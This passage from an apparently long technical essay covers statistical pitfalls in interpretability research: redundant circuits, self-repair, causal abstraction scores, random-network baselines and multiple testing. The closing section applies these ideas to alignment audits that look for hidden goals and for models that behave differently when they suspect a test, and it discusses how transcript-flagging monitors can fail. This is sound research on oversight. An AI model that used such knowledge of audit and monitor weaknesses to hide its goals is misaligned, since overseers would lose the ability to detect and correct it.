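| Marginal dependence and causal effect | Something assigns the feature's value at random, as in a randomised trial. |
| Marginal and conditional dependence | The feature is independent of the others. Conditional irrelevance then implies marginal irrelevance, but not the reverse. |

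A network's output is always an exact function of its activations, so the first result fails mainly because of redundancy, as with a and b. The proof also treats "does not depend on" as "has a zero derivative", which is valid only if the feature's values form one unbroken range. Suppose e could take any value from −4 to −2 or from 2 to 4. An output that depended on e only through its sign would have a zero derivative with respect to e at all of these values.

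Squared error isn't enough for the second result because it only assesses how well the average response is predicted. By that measure, a feature that affects how much the response varies, but not its average, would seem to have no predictive value.

An experimenter can easily randomise an activation in a network by overwriting it with random values. The activations that the network computes itself are not randomised in this way, so an activation can predict the output without affecting it. For example, if activations a and b always have the same value but only a affects the output, b still predicts the output.

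The fourth result holds in only one direction because of interactions such as c·d, where neither activation alone is informative about the product but the two together determine it. Raskutti and colleagues prove this with XOR, the equivalent rule for two fair coins, where Y is 1 when exactly one coin shows 1. Their later example fails because Y equals X₁, so nothing can add information about Y once X₁ is known.

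Their simulations list the inputs of an XOR-like function as causally relevant. But the third result implies that these inputs are causally irrelevant under the paper's own definition, because they are random and have no marginal relation to the response.

Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten mechanisms, each with 18 features, and computed importance scores with a range of methods. Redundant pairs and mediated chains are most relevant to correlated activations. In a redundant pair, the response depends on the average of two nearly identical features. In a mediated chain, like the one used earlier to illustrate Shapley values, only the last feature, x₃, enters the formula for the response.

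| Feature | Predicts the response | Adds information to the others | Is in the formula | Changes the response when set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second member of a redundant pair | yes | very little | yes | yes |
| x₁ in a chain | yes | no | no | yes, through x₂ and x₃ |

Raskutti and colleagues list the second member of a pair as causally irrelevant, but setting its value changes the response because the formula for the response includes it. They also list it as conditionally irrelevant, which is not strictly true because it is a noisy copy rather than an exact one.

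Integrated gradients and permutation importance gave the near-copies high scores, while the lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from each correlated group, gave them zero. Dropping one feature at a time and refitting the predictor made hardly any difference for either member of a pair, so that method missed both. In the chains, x₁ and x₂ got high scores from correlation but zero from MinShap, which takes the smallest contribution a feature makes to any group instead of the average. But MinShap also gave zero to every feature in the simulations with pure interactions, where each feature is useless without its partner.

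When an experimenter patches an early activation, later activations that depend on it change too. Only correlated activations that do not depend on it, such as those in the same layer, keep their old values and can form an unnatural combination with the patched one.

### Settling the dispute for a particular claim

Whether an unusual combination is a fair test depends on which states the claim covers. A claim that somebody could control a model by overwriting an activation covers every state that person could create, so a patch that produces an unusual combination is good evidence. But a claim that the model relies on the activation in ordinary use covers only the states that ordinary inputs produce.

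To test a claim about how a model ordinarily uses a feature, the experimenter can search for natural inputs that combine the new value of the patched feature with the old values of its correlates. If the model's output on these inputs matches its output after the patch in several different contexts, the effect probably didn't depend on an unnatural state. If the outputs differ, the patch has done something besides changing the feature.

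Sometimes even a large sample will contain no such inputs. In that case, observing the model in ordinary use cannot separate the feature from its correlates, so the experimenter should patch them at the same time and make the claim about the group. In the altered network with k = 10, patching a and b at the same time changes the output by 2, the same amount as changing Z.

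## Redundant pathways and rival explanations

An intervention can show that a component affects the output, but researchers usually also want to say which components produce the output and which algorithm they carry out. Several different explanations of this kind often pass the same tests, so people disagree about whether interventions can ever single one out.

### Two sufficient pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. The input X is 0 or 1, two components copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1:

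A = X,  B = X,  Y = A or B.

The output always equals X. Ablating A or B alone (setting it to 0) does not change the output, as in the earlier circuit where either component was enough. Ablating both fixes the output at 0. A researcher who ablated only one component at a time would miss this and might conclude that neither matters.

The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check whether the remainder still behaves like the whole network. If a network has two interchangeable components, A and B, and either is enough to produce its behavior, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only one that describes the whole network, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No rule that treats the two components alike can break the tie, because exchanging them leaves the network unchanged.

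Setting single components to chosen values does decide between the circuits. The table compares the network's output with the output each circuit predicts when everything outside that circuit is held at 0.

| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

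Only {A, B} is right in every row. Ablating A refutes {A}, although the result seemed uninformative. If A were the whole mechanism, removing it would have fixed the output at 0. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, so A isn't idle.

### Self-repair in language models

In the two-pathway network, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. In language models, one part can also change what it does when another is removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might train it to work without them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour across several families of models. The repair was incomplete, varied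 a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcompensated.

Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and a later layer adds 1.6 more than usual when the first is ablated. Ablating the first layer then lowers the logit by only 0.4, a fifth of what that layer contributes. If the later layer instead adds 2.3 more than usual, ablation raises the logit by 0.3 and the first layer appears harmful.

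A null ablation result has at least three possible explanations, which two further experiments can distinguish. The first experiment is to ablate component A while holding all later components at their original values, so that they can't compensate. The second is to ablate A together with its suspected substitute, B.

| Why ablating A changes nothing | Ablate A, later components held fixed | Ablate A and B |
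|---|---|---|
| A is idle | no change | same as ablating B alone |
| B steps in when A is missing | output changes | output changes |
| B was already sufficient | no change | output changes |

Layers also counteract one another in unmodified models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the contributions of adjacent layers tended to point in opposing directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart did not. If two contributions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one.

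A fifth is too little to hide a whole layer, but Patrawala and colleagues also found a set of directions along which the next layer fully cancels the previous layer's contribution. A feature written along these directions could be easy to read from one layer's output and have almost no effect beyond the next layer. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or the Phi models, and in OLMo 7B it appeared between 5% and 21% of the way through training.

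### Causal abstraction and its score

A circuit is only a list of components and connections. Causal abstraction is the stronger claim that the network implements a particular algorithm, with X as one of its variables. To support this claim, a researcher needs a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the activations and then applying the map must give the same result as intervening on the variables directly.

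*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. A *constructive* abstraction specifies this by assigning each variable its own block of activations. The blocks can't overlap, though some activations may belong to none.

The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
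2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set one variable to the value it takes on the source input.
3. Run the network on the base input, but replace that variable's block with the activations it has on the source input.
4. Repeat for many pairs and report how often the two outputs match.

Suppose an algorithm copies X into a variable V and outputs V, and we test it on the two-pathway network with inputs drawn by fair coin tosses. If A is the block for V, the network's output differs from the algorithm's only when the base is 1 and the source is 0, because B keeps the network's output at 1. The IIA is therefore 75% for A or B alone and 100% for both together. An activation with no effect would still score 50%, since the base and the source agree half the time.

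### How many explanations fit a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit's activations were consistent with 535.8 interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total across the circuits.

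They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

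These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a more informative measure, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two faithful circuits with a score near 0 are much more serious rivals than two with a score near 1. The 85 circuits passed only the test in the first row of the earlier table, so interventions on single neurons might rule out many of them. That objection doesn't apply to the 159 mappings, which had already passed an interventional test.

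Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for rival explanations in pretrained language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Some questions took two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with those from the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

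Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On some questions one neuron was enough to change the model's preference, and on one question it took eight. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

The neurons' effects roughly added up, so these subsets need not be separate pathways like A and B. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 1. If the preference is 4, any five neurons can reverse it, and the group contains two non-overlapping sets of five. If the preference is 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, so any two sufficient sets must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this account. Non-overlapping subsets existed on 13 of the 15 questions where the preference was below 4, but on only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

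### Maps that are too flexible

The blocks so far have consisted of whole neurons, but a network may spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore applies an invertible map to a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and then inverts the map. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation, and researchers train it to maximize the IIA.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

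- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer has different activations for every input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from real inputs, which are the swaps IIA uses. Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table, regardless of how the network normally computes its answer. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input and assign the values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, it can convert the mixed coordinates into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

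The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in experiments even untrained networks passed. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights on the name-completion task, in which the model should supply the name that hasn't been repeated, and flexible maps reached an IIA of 100%. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

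Where a variable appears to be can also depend on the map used to look for it. In a small network that compares two pairs of vectors, the algorithm's variables were hard to find in the third layer with linear maps, but could be found in every layer with flexible maps.

The natural reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a new triviality argument, a type of philosophical argument that almost any system can count as implementing almost any computation. It notes that the required maps look gerrymandered and must be very complex. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends non-overlapping blocks, penalties for maps that ignore real causal influence, and interventions on several variables at once. It grants that a sufficiently complex map could still pass.

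Another safeguard is to test a map on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on some names and tested them on others, the IIA was low.

Allowing only linear maps is reasonable if the network stores the variable linearly, but a high IIA then isn't independent evidence that it does. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the name task but say they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

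### The subspace illusion and the reply

A linear map can mislead even when the experimenter swaps only one coordinate. As described earlier, a direction can combine a part that tracks the feature but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but normally stays constant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* looked for such directions in GPT-2 on the name task. It used DAS to find directions that encode whether the repeated name came first or second, then patched them between prompts that differed only in this respect.

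| What they patched | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name-copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
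| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Preference here is the difference between the two names' logits, so a drop of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The direction in the MLP layer nearly halved the preference, but most of this effect came from a part of the direction that isn't passed to later layers. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the right name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks.

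Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard an IIA of about 4%, from a model that gets 91.6% of the answers right, as a failure to find any structure. In their own experiments, a direction scored 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, so they agree with Makelov et al. about where the information is. They also object that the preference can drop by half without changing any answers. That is true, but several components that each halve the preference could together change the answer.

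Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions can reject a direction that carries the signal. Their example is a network from the original study, which has three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit carries the input to the output. If x is 1 and the experimenter patches in the value of h₃ from an input of 5, the output is 5. Removing the part of the h₃ direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along what remains gives an output of only 1.8, so h₃ would count as an illusion under the test.

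This calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Subspace patching requires a direction of length 1, and patching along the rescaled direction gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes the test. But the direction (1, 1, 0), the original study's example of an illusion, also passes, because the part of it that affects the output lies along the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it here, though for a different reason.

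The original study acknowledges that the distinction is artificial in such a small network. Rotating the three hidden units gives an equivalent network in which the supposed illusion takes the role of h₃. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The GPT-2 result is therefore better evidence that a direction can control an output without being part of the normal computation.

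### Who chooses the variables

Researchers choose whether to describe a network in terms of neurons or rotated coordinates, how flexible a map can be, and which algorithms to test. One side of the dispute concludes that no test that depends on these choices is neutral. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an explanation as the answer to a task with three parts: the questions it should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. No version of the task is correct for every purpose, and a researcher could choose one that favours the explanation they prefer. On this pragmatic view, a good explanation helps people predict and control the network.

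Realists reply that the network implements one particular algorithm, and that rivals survive only because researchers haven't yet collected enough evidence. The two-pathway network supports this view, since a few more interventions left only {A, B}. More generally, if an explanation answers every question exactly, new questions can only reduce the number of rivals that do equally well. But explanations of large language models are nearly always approximate, and new questions can also change which approximate explanation is best.

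Each side is right about a different kind of rival explanation. If two explanations predict different outputs for some intervention, the experimenter can run that intervention, and the result doesn't depend on who chose the variables. If they predict the same outputs for every possible intervention, as the three-unit network and its rotated version do, no evidence can tell them apart. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A realist could accept this and call the two explanations one algorithm in two notations.

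In practice, most rival explanations probably predict different results for some intervention that nobody has tried. That intervention is hard to find in a large network, where a pathway may matter only in certain contexts.

### Interventions that would decide

A simple extra experiment can sometimes distinguish between rival explanations. Yavuz found that setting 12 neurons in a small model to zero lowered its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons might carry information about the particular capital, or they might supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any such question. Only the first explanation predicts that swapping in their activations from a question about a different capital will change the preference. The swap had almost no effect, which favours the constant signal.

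The most useful interventions for comparing rival circuits are on components that belong to only one of them, first separately and then together. The replacement values should include both zero and values from other inputs. To compare rival maps, researchers can use names, topics and sentence patterns that were not used to fit the maps, and swap several variables at once.

To tell rival algorithms apart, we need pairs of inputs for which swapping the stored value would lead to different outputs under each algorithm. In the name task, one algorithm might store *which name* is repeated and output the other name. Another might store *whether the repeated name came first or second* and output the name in the other position. Both give the right answer on every ordinary prompt.

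The base prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source prompt is the same text with the first two names reversed. John is the repeated name in both, so swapping in the source's stored name leaves the answer as "Mary". Swapping in the source's stored position marks the second name as the repeated one, so the answer becomes "John".

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* used pairs of this kind. Patching the whole residual stream at the last word, after the ninth of GPT-2's 12 layers, changed the answer on 54.8% of the prompts. This is good evidence that the model uses that position, because the patch involved no fitted map. On the other 45.2%, later layers may have read the order of the names again from earlier words. Patching those words too would test this.

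## Comparison models and error rates

Whether 80% accuracy is impressive for a probe depends on what else would score 80%. Researchers usually compare the probe with guessing. Critics want interpretability findings to beat a stricter baseline, a network with random weights, because many methods also produce plausible explanations of such networks.

### Random networks as a comparison

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some reached significance by chance.

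*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with a BERT model whose weights are random. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted the answer better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests removes chance correlations, but it doesn't help when a random network really does carry readable information about the label. The proposed remedy is to run the same method on B random networks and compute a p-value as in the conditional randomisation test:

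p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the result is significant at the 5% level if at most four of them match the trained network, since 5/101 is just under 0.05. The smallest possible p with B random networks is 1/(B + 1), so 20 can be enough if none match. One random network in twenty can still pass a test at the 5% level, so the proposal's claim that no dead-salmon results can remain if all the weights are random is too strong.

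Three experiments compared linear probes on a trained model with probes on 100 random versions of it.

| Property | Model | Layers that beat guessing | Layers that beat the random versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all | none |
| Parts of speech | BERT | all | middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | all | clearly so by the final layers |

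In the experiment on places, the random versions kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38, and the trained layers did somewhat better than that. A researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with a map that was already mostly in the embeddings.

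### What each comparison tests

A probe that scores lower on a trained network than on a random one does not show that the trained network lacks the information. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a random invertible matrix R, so that h = Rx. Any probe w·x on the input can be reproduced exactly on h with weights (R⁻¹)ᵀw, so a linear probe can read from h everything it could read from x. Layers in a real network are more complicated, but a probe can still distinguish words such as "awful" and "superb" after random layers have processed them. A trained network may carry the same information, and use it, without making it any easier for a probe to read.

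The BERT result on sentiment therefore still rejects the marginal null, since the activations do predict sentiment, but it fails to reject the null that training made no difference to how well a linear probe can predict sentiment. Using a different comparison model would test a different null.

| Comparison | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations carry no readable information about the label. |
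| All weights random | Training did not make the property easier to read. |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The trained layers add nothing to what random layers would preserve. |
| One block of layers random | Training that block made no difference. |
| A partly trained version | The rest of the training made no difference. |
| Randomly rotated activations | The property is no more tied to single neurons than to arbitrary directions. |

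Rotating the activations can test a claim about individual neurons but not a linear probe, which can undo the rotation just as it can undo R.

The right comparison depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that a model *learned* to represent sentiment needs to compare it with an untrained network with random weights. A company that only wants a working alarm can skip this comparison, because the alarm is still useful if it would work equally well on an untrained network.

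### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. As a control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each word's embedding. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked words.

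In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. A good description score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the transformer learned.

The features did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, which suggests that the random models' features respond to single words. Such features are easy to describe, because a random network still treats "river"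 differently from "bank". Heap and colleagues conclude only that the average score can't show that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests whether these autoencoders beat random baselines. What a baseline tests depends on which part the researcher randomises. A random transformer tests what the transformer's training contributed. To test the contribution of the autoencoder's training, the researcher would use a dictionary of random directions instead.

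### Tests for circuits

A circuit can be much better than a random set of connections and still be a poor account of the model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) treat these as separate questions in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. In three of their tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in some respect.

| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The probability that the circuit outscores the full model on a random input is within 0.1 of one half. |
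| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains is independent of the full model's score. |
| Minimality | Removing any connection in the circuit does more damage than removing one from a randomly added path, more than 90% of the time. |

They tested two circuits compiled from written programs, whose true structure is known, and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

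| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Inputs on which the circuit outscored the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass | always tied |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass | 3% |
| Docstring (naming the next variable) | fail | fail | disputed | 10% |
| Name completion | fail | fail | fail | 24% |
| Greater-than (a later year) | fail | fail | fail | 7% |

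The docstring entry is disputed because the main text describes the circuit as minimal, while an appendix reports that it failed the minimality test and that fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones.

A pass here means only that the test did not find a flaw. Small samples make passing easier, and the induction data had only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw. The equivalence test also mishandles ties. A perfect copy of the model never outscores it, so the probability that it does is 0, and the null as written is false for the circuit it is meant to describe. Shi and colleagues count the compiled circuits as passing by design. Splitting ties evenly would fix the problem.

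In their other tests, Shi and colleagues compared circuits with random ones. The name and greater-than circuits were more faithful to the model than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, although both had failed all three ideal tests. Both also contained unnecessary connections, since removing about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and a fifth of the name circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

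Damage from removal was an unreliable measure because, on the same two tasks, replacing activations throughout the model with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations.

### How much circuits vary

Researchers find a circuit using a sample of prompts, so another sample might have produced a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured this variation for EAP-IG, which averages derivatives between two prompts. It repeated the search on 100 datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts, for three tasks and three models. Overlap is again the share of two circuits' connections that appear in both.

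| What changed between searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Two circuits with 25 connections each would have an overlap of about 0.56 if they shared 18. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. The order of the results is odd, because resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new data. Some of the instability may come from the repeated prompts in each resampled dataset.

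Better approximations would not remove all the variation. In GPT-2 Small, even the exact effect of a connection varied across inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The search then applies a cutoff, so a small change in a connection's average effect can add or drop it.

The search settings also mattered. On the name task in an instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits found by one variant of the method had an overlap of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. Those circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, and they gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Disagreement among such poor circuits is weak evidence that good ones would disagree. The overlap also counts every connection equally, so it could be low even if a core set of connections were stable across circuits.

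### Intervals that allow for watching

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems sufficient. With ordinary 95% intervals, each check adds another chance of error, so the overall error rate rises above 5%. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. It applies to any score between 0 and 1, averaged over a declared population of inputs and interventions.

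The simplest version divides the 5% risk among all possible stopping points. After n runs, the interval extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²).

The δₙ add up to 0.05 over all n. At 1,000 runs the margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a similar interval that is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance.

A second version of the interval uses betting, as Teneggi and Sulam's concept tests do, and is usually much narrower. A gambler bets against each possible value of the true average, and the interval excludes the values for which the gambler's wealth reaches 20. When the scores vary little, the interval excludes wrong values quickly.

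Asiaee tested both versions on name completion in GPT-2, scoring each circuit by the share of the clean answer's advantage that patching restored. A circuit of 13 attention heads averaged 0.972. The betting method confirmed a true average of at least 0.90 after 102 prompts, and the simpler method did so after 1,875. A circuit of only three heads averaged 0.964 and passed the same threshold after 110 prompts, so passing it is weak evidence about which heads belong in the circuit.

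The guarantee also holds only for the declared interventions. Asiaee kept half of the units in one layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, then compared the reduced network with the original. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, and 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

Some researchers favor interventions they suspect will reveal failures. An ordinary average would then overestimate how common failures are. Asiaee's method corrects for this by weighting each result by the intervention's declared probability divided by the probability with which the researcher actually chose it.

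### Thousands of features at once

Suppose a researcher tests each of the 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder for a relation to deception, using a 5% threshold. If 200 features are related to deception and the test detects 80% of them, the researcher will find 160 of these features, and about 809 of the other 16,184 will pass by chance. Roughly 83% of the reported features will be false positives, even though every test worked as intended.

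The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000003 here. This limits the chance of any false positives to 5%. The correction is hard to use with the random-network test, which would need 327,679 random networks to reach that threshold.

An approach that takes less computation is to record the highest score among all the features in each random network and compare every feature in the trained network with those maxima. With 100 random networks, a feature that beats all the maxima has a corrected p-value of 1/101. This standard is strict, so a researcher who can tolerate some false positives may prefer to control the false discovery rate, as knockoffs do. Asiaee recommends either correcting for the search or stating that the intervals are optimistic because the researcher selected the best-looking results.

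### Bounding an effect after a null result

A test that finds nothing leaves open how large an effect it could have missed. Suppose that an experimenter ablates a component on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and the model's answer never changes. If the true rate of change were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The experimenter can therefore say with 95% confidence that the ablation changes at most 0.3% of answers. If the ablation changes no answers in n trials, this limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials with no changes.

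This calculation requires prompts sampled independently from the population the claim is about. If the 1,000 prompts came from 20 templates, and all the prompts from a template behaved alike, the experiment would contain only 20 independent trials and the limit would be 14%. The experimenter must also have chosen the number of trials in advance, because someone who starts again after every failure will eventually get 1,000 clean trials in a row, even if failures are common. The limit applies only to the replacement value the experimenter used, so another kind of ablation could change far more answers.

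A bound of this sort would make a pass on the circuit tests more informative, because without one, "we found no dependence" could mean either that the dependence is tiny or that 40 sequences were too few to detect it.

### Disclosing assumptions

More data and better corrections can't show that a patch affected only the pathway under study. Lin and Liu therefore propose that papers with causal claims say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list its assumptions in a numbered section, explain how each core assumption could fail a test, and discuss what would follow if it did. For the name-completion circuit, the assumptions would be that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate others, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour.

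They distinguish these assumptions from validation scores such as faithfulness. Running the network with a chosen replacement value measures the effect of that replacement without further assumptions. Inferring the mechanism from that effect requires the assumptions. The two-pathway network, where either copy of the input is enough, shows that perfect faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a claim about the mechanism is correct.

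Of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's first audit, six discussed some assumptions, though not in a dedicated section. Five treated a validation score as causal support without stating what else the causal claim required, and three did so in part. In the second audit, of 30 papers, 19 or 26 treated a validation score this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders.

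The coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for the substitution and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to recognise. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague, or that abstracts were the wrong place to look. The proposal doesn't depend on the counts, since a reader needs to know a causal claim's assumptions no matter how many papers omit them.

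Lin and Liu consider the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and answer that reviewers should look for assumptions that could turn out to be false. Another objection is that exploratory work needs none of this, because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this objection and exempts exploration from its framework. Lin and Liu's rules apply only to papers that use causal language.

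The exemption is reasonable as long as the researcher does not test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. For example, a researcher could search all 16,384 features on one set of prompts, choose the most promising, and test only that feature on new prompts. The search then needs no correction, and the single test can use the ordinary 5% threshold.

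## Which hypothesis an alignment audit needs

An alignment audit checks whether a model has unwanted goals or behaviours, often before release. People use the result to decide whether to release, monitor or retrain the model. Each decision depends on a different hypothesis, so a finding that justifies one decision may not help with another.

| What the auditor wants to do | Hypothesis | Null hypothesis |
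|---|---|---|
| Flag bad transcripts | A score computed from activations predicts bad behaviour in deployment. | In deployment, the score is independent of bad behaviour. |
| Explain one action | On this input, changing the feature would have changed the action. | Setting the feature to another value leaves this action as it was. |
| Predict what the model would do if it did not suspect a test | Removing the suspicion, and nothing else, changes the behaviour. | Removing the suspicion leaves the behaviour as it was. |
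| Rule out a hidden goal | Any effect of such a goal is below a stated size. | The effect is at least that size. |
| Repair the model | The behaviour stays away on inputs that played no part in designing the repair. | On new inputs, the behaviour is as common as before. |

To rule out a hidden goal, the auditor has to start by assuming that the goal exists and matters, then collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. Failing to find the goal in a search is not enough evidence by itself.

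### Flagging transcripts

A flag needs only marginal dependence, as long as that dependence holds in deployment. *White-Box Interpretability* is a set of notes on the *System Card* (2026), the report Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The notes describe an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts with a 99th-percentile cutoff.

As with descriptions of features, most flags are false alarms when the target is rare. If such a cutoff selects 1% of transcripts and 1 in 10,000 is bad, at least 99 of every 100 flagged transcripts are harmless. That is acceptable if somebody reads every flagged transcript.

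A flag that works on training transcripts must be tested again in deployment, where the mix of inputs is different. Perfect aliasing, where two labels coincide on every example used to build the flag, can go undetected until then.

### A model with a planted goal

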